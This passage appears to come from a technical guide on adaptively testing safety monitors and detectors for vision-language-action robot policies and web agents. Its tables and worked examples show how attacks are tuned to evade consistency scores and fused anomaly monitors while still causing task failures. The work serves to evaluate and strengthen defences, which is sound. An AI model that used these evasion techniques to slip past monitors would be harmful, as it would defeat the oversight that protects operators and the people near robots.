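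An adaptive test can also be too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, but stronger ones lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences, in most cases to that of an undefended model. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. The stronger attacks used only well-known techniques and were usually simpler than the developers' own.

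*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, so an old attack no longer counts as adaptive if the defence later changes. In the retraining experiments of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, for example, nearly half of the apparent robustness on the Long suite disappeared once they recomputed the patches for the new weights. Anyone who refits a score or adds another one to a monitor should likewise recompute the attack.

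### What the attacker knows and wants

The evaluator starts by writing down the attacker's knowledge, abilities and goal. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. For a fused monitor, this includes the scores, their weights, the threshold and the robot's response to an alarm. A defence may keep a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't work it out by using the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image are a better secret than a hidden threshold, which an attacker can estimate by trying different images and watching when the robot stops.

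The attacker's abilities should be the same with and without the defence. If the adaptive attack gets a larger patch or a higher pixel limit than the ordinary attack, the comparison can't show how much knowing the detector helped the attacker.

An evaluator has to define the attacker's goal more carefully for a detector than for a policy alone. If an attack counts as successful whenever the detector raises no alarm, even a harmless image qualifies. Counting every incomplete task instead would treat a timely stop the same as a broken glass. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate websites, avoids both errors by counting an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's chosen action, such as downloading a file, and the defence fails to catch it. For a robot, the equivalent is an unprotected failure,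 in which the task fails without an alarm. An attacker who wants the robot to stop has a different goal, which needs a separate test.

In the same benchmark, the adaptive attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its weights or gradients. It refines its attack separately for each defence, using that defence's feedback. An adaptive attack therefore does not have to be white-box. A builder worried about a printed patch made on a public model could test against an attacker who has full knowledge of the detector but does not know the robot's own fine-tuned weights.

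### Putting the whole defence into the search

The attack search then has to include every score that can raise an alarm. A common objective is

$$\max_{x'}\;\; H(x') - \sum_k \lambda_k\, s_k(x')$$

where $x'$ is an image within the permitted limit, $H$ estimates the harm to the task, and $s_k$ is one of the detector's scores. The evasion weight $\lambda_k$ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping that score low. At zero, the attack ignores the score. The evaluator repeats the search with several weights, because nobody knows in advance which balance will do most harm without an alarm.

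If an attack doesn't target every score, the result is hard to interpret. When one score is suppressed and the other still raises the alarm, the combination may be strong, or the attack may never have tried to suppress the second score. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the complete defence where possible, and concentrating on a single component when a complicated defence depends on it.

Some scores have no useful gradient. The plan–action consistency score, for example, is computed by looking words up in a list, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves it unchanged. An evaluator can search for attacks using a smooth approximation of the score, then run the real detector to count alarms. Without the approximation, the search may fail only because it lacks a gradient, a problem that a patient attacker could get around.

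*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies attacks on the wording of robot instructions, is a good model for the comparison. Its defences are filters that clean up the text before the policy receives it. The attacker searches again with each filter in place, and the researchers score the result on the same episodes as the undefended attack, so an easier selection of episodes can't make the defence look better. If a filter turns a harmless-looking instruction into a different command that serves the attacker, the study counts this as a failure of the defence. A camera defence that masks the object the robot needs should also count as a failure.

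### Evading the consistency score costs nothing

Trinh and colleagues tested the consistency score against four versions of one attack. Each replaces the object named in DeepThinkVLA's plan, and the versions differ in which signs of tampering the attacker hides. The table gives AUROCs for the whole score and for its object and direction parts.

| What the attacker hides | Object part | Direction part | Whole score |
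|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.996 |
| Mismatched direction words | 1.000 | 0.223 | 0.991 |
| The missing object name | 0.492 | 0.500 | 0.493 |
| Both | 0.492 | 0.223 | 0.259 |

Hiding the direction words makes almost no difference, because nearly all the detection comes from the object part, one of the score's four parts. Once the correct object name is back in the plan, the whole score detects attacks no better than chance. An attacker therefore has to defeat only the object part, which supports Tramèr and colleagues' advice to find the component a defence depends on.

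The AUROC of 0.493 may be a harder case for the defender than the 0.259 in the last row, because at 0.493 the score barely separates altered plans from clean ones in either direction. At 0.259, the altered plans tend to look more consistent than clean ones. A defender who noticed this could also treat unusually high agreement as suspicious, and reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.741 on these plans.

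Trinh and colleagues also ran the attack live. The score flagged 98.9% of cases when the attacker didn't try to evade it and 5.5% when the attacker restored the object name, compared with 6.3% of clean cases. Both versions lowered task success by about eight percentage points, so evading the score didn't weaken the attack. The correct name satisfied the check, but the wrong name still disrupted the task.

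The attacker has to edit the plan inside the running policy, so the result shows a weakness in the score but doesn't measure an attack through the camera.

### The fused monitor at three evasion weights

The fused monitor's adaptive test does use camera images. Trinh and colleagues took PGD-10 at 8/255 and subtracted a penalty from its objective:

$$L(x') - \lambda\, d_k(\hat a_t)^2$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary attack loss, $d_k$ is the Mahalanobis distance used in the action-anomaly score, and $\hat a_t$ is a smooth estimate of the policy's command. The attack needs this estimate because DeepThinkVLA picks each number in a command from 2,048 discrete values, and that choice has no useful gradient. When $\lambda = 0$, the attack is ordinary PGD-10.

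The monitor gave equal weight to the text and action scores and stopped the robot at every alarm. Each row below covers 150 episodes. The last column is 100% minus the published percentages of completed and flagged episodes.

| Suite | Evasion weight λ | AUROC | Raw success | Defended success | Flagged | Unprotected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0 | 0.895 | 68.0% | 59.3% | 14.0% | 26.7% |
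| Object | 1 | 0.717 | 48.7% | 46.0% | 10.7% | 43.3% |
| Object | 10 | 0.669 | 50.7% | 46.0% | 7.3% | 46.7% |
| Spatial | 0 | 0.903 | 64.7% | 55.3% | 28.0% | 16.7% |
| Spatial | 1 | 0.794 | 64.0% | 56.7% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Spatial | 10 | 0.790 | 60.7% | 50.7% | 30.7% | 18.7% |

The AUROC falls on both suites, so the penalty makes attacked episodes harder to tell from clean ones. The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that defended success also falls as the evasion weight increases. On Object, defended success falls by 13.3 points between weights of 0 and 1 and then stays the same. On Spatial, it rises slightly before falling, but each rate has a margin of error of about eight points, so the three figures are compatible with no change.

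On Object, defended success fell because the policy failed more often. As the weight rose from 0 to 10, raw success fell by 17.3 points and defended success by 13.3 points. The monitor fired less often at the higher weight, so it stopped 7 episodes that would have succeeded, down from 13.

The attacker's gain is clearer in the number of unprotected failures, which rose from 40 episodes to 70 on Object. Of the 30 extra failures, 26 came from the attack causing more failures and 4 from the monitor stopping fewer of them. The monitor was still of little use on Object. At the highest evasion weight it flagged 7.3% of attacked episodes, a smaller share than the 10.7% to 12.0% of clean Object episodes it flagged in the main test.

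The monitor held up better on Spatial, where it stopped 28 of 53 failing episodes under ordinary PGD-10 and 31 of 59 at the highest evasion weight. The AUROC still fell from 0.903 to 0.790, so an adaptive test also needs to report alarms at the threshold the robot will use. Carlini and colleagues also recommend showing how clean performance changes with the threshold, so readers can judge other settings.

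### A warning sign in the Object results

Adding a penalty for detection should not make an attack more harmful. The attacker chooses from the same images with or without the penalty, so a perfect search for harm alone ($\lambda = 0$) would do at least as much damage. The drop in raw success on Object is too large to be chance, so the ordinary attack must have missed images that were much more harmful within the same limit.

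A likely reason is that its loss rewards any change from the policy's clean choices, even a change to a neighbouring value that hardly alters the arm's course, rather than measuring task failure. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values mean a stronger attack, and they found that many failed evaluations had used an inconsistent one. The penalty could also have caused failures by accident, because it pulls each command toward the task's average command, and an arm that keeps making average movements may never grasp anything. That would explain why evasion and harm increased together on Object, though not why raw success barely changed on Spatial.

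The number of steps may also have contributed. According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks on standard image classifiers at 8/255 usually need up to 100 or 1,000 steps to converge. They suggest doubling the number of steps until the attack stops improving. Extra steps slow down every robot episode, so an evaluator could do this check on recorded frames first, then run full episodes with only the strongest version of the attack.

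Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that their attack targets the action score but not both scores together, and they expect a joint attack to do more damage. Attacking the text score as well may gain little on average. With clean agreement at 0.867 and equal weights, the text score adds only about 0.07 to the fused score, while the action rank can add up to 0.5. But the robot stops based on the highest score in an episode, so a few badly written plans could matter, and a joint attack might remove them. Until someone tests a joint attack, 46.0% on Object and 50.7% on Spatial are upper bounds on the monitor's worst-case defended success, because a better attack could push both lower.

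### When a trade-off is evidence

A good detector forces the attacker to choose between ruining the task and keeping the score low. The patches designed to evade the joint-sensor check of Wang, Xu and Li showed this tradeoff, but the attacker could evade the consistency score without doing less harm.

A poor search can produce the same pattern. Suppose an attacker can choose from only three images, and the alarm threshold is 4.

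| Image | Harm | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | yes |
| B | 4 | 3 | no |
| C | 1 | 0 | no |

An attacker who maximises harm minus $\lambda$ times the score chooses A if $\lambda$ is below 1.125 and C if it is above, but never chooses B. At $\lambda = 1.1$, the totals are 1.2 for A, 0.7 for B and 1 for C. B avoids the alarm and does four times as much harm as C, but an evaluator who tried a hundred values of $\lambda$ would miss it. They would find only A, a harmful image that the detector catches, and C, a nearly harmless one that it misses, and might conclude that the detector works. Searching directly for the most harmful image below the threshold would find B.

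A few checks help show whether the search is reliable. The version with no evasion weight should be at least as harmful as the others, which was not the case on Object. At the highest evasion weights, the detector's score should fall to its clean level. If it stays high, the search may be failing at evasion, which would make the detector look better than it is. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying any new attack on a defence that the evaluator knows to be weak. If the search can't defeat a deliberately poor detector, its failure against a better one is not evidence that the better one works.

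Another useful check is to run the attack search with no limit on image changes. An attacker who could replace the whole picture could show the arm where it really is and the target object somewhere else. The robot would then reach smoothly for the wrong place, and both the action score and the joint-sensor check would probably miss the attack. If the search still can't find a way to make the robot fail without raising an alarm, the search is probably broken.

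A test should also give the attacker more than one way to cause harm, because a detector may stop every patch that imitates a robot arm and miss one that disguises an object. Against detectors that examine a network's activations, Tramèr and colleagues found it effective to imitate the internal features of an ordinary image from another class. For a robot, the closest equivalent would be to imitate the features of a clean frame that requires a different movement. Activation probes need this kind of test, including the one by Horiba and colleagues, who used fixed patches and name robustness to unseen attacks as future work.

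### Reporting the worst case

Averaging results over several attacks understates what a determined attacker could achieve. Zhu and colleagues tested their image-repair defence on OpenVLA with patches from four methods, all generated in advance without the defence in the search. Over the four LIBERO suites, defended success was 52.9%, 53.8%, 54.6% and 38.3% for the four methods. The average is 49.9%, but an attacker can pick the method that reduces success to 38.3%.

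Even that may be too favourable, because different attacks can spoil different episodes. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each example and only then averaging:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a}\, D_i(a)$$

Here $D_i(a)$ is 1 if the defended robot completes episode $i$ under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. If one attack makes the robot fail only the first half of the episodes and another only the second half, the success rate is 50% under each attack, but the per-episode worst-case success rate is 0%. Zhu and colleagues used the same starting positions and patch placements for all their attacks, so they could calculate this worst-case rate from their existing runs, and it can't be higher than 38.3%.

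With robots, unlike most image classifiers, the same episode may succeed on one run and fail on the next. If each run had a 50% chance of success, only about 6% of episodes would succeed on all four of four runs, even if every run used the same attack. An evaluator should therefore fix the random seeds or, where that isn't possible, run a single attack as many times as there are attacks in the test, as a control. If the aim is to prevent unprotected failures, the evaluator can instead count an episode as lost when any attack makes it fail without an alarm.

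A proof can replace part of the adaptive testing. The action guarantee of *CertVLA* covers every patch within its size limit, even when the attacker knows the masks. Any part of a defence without a certificate still needs an adaptive test, preferably by people who didn't build it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-evaluated existing ones.
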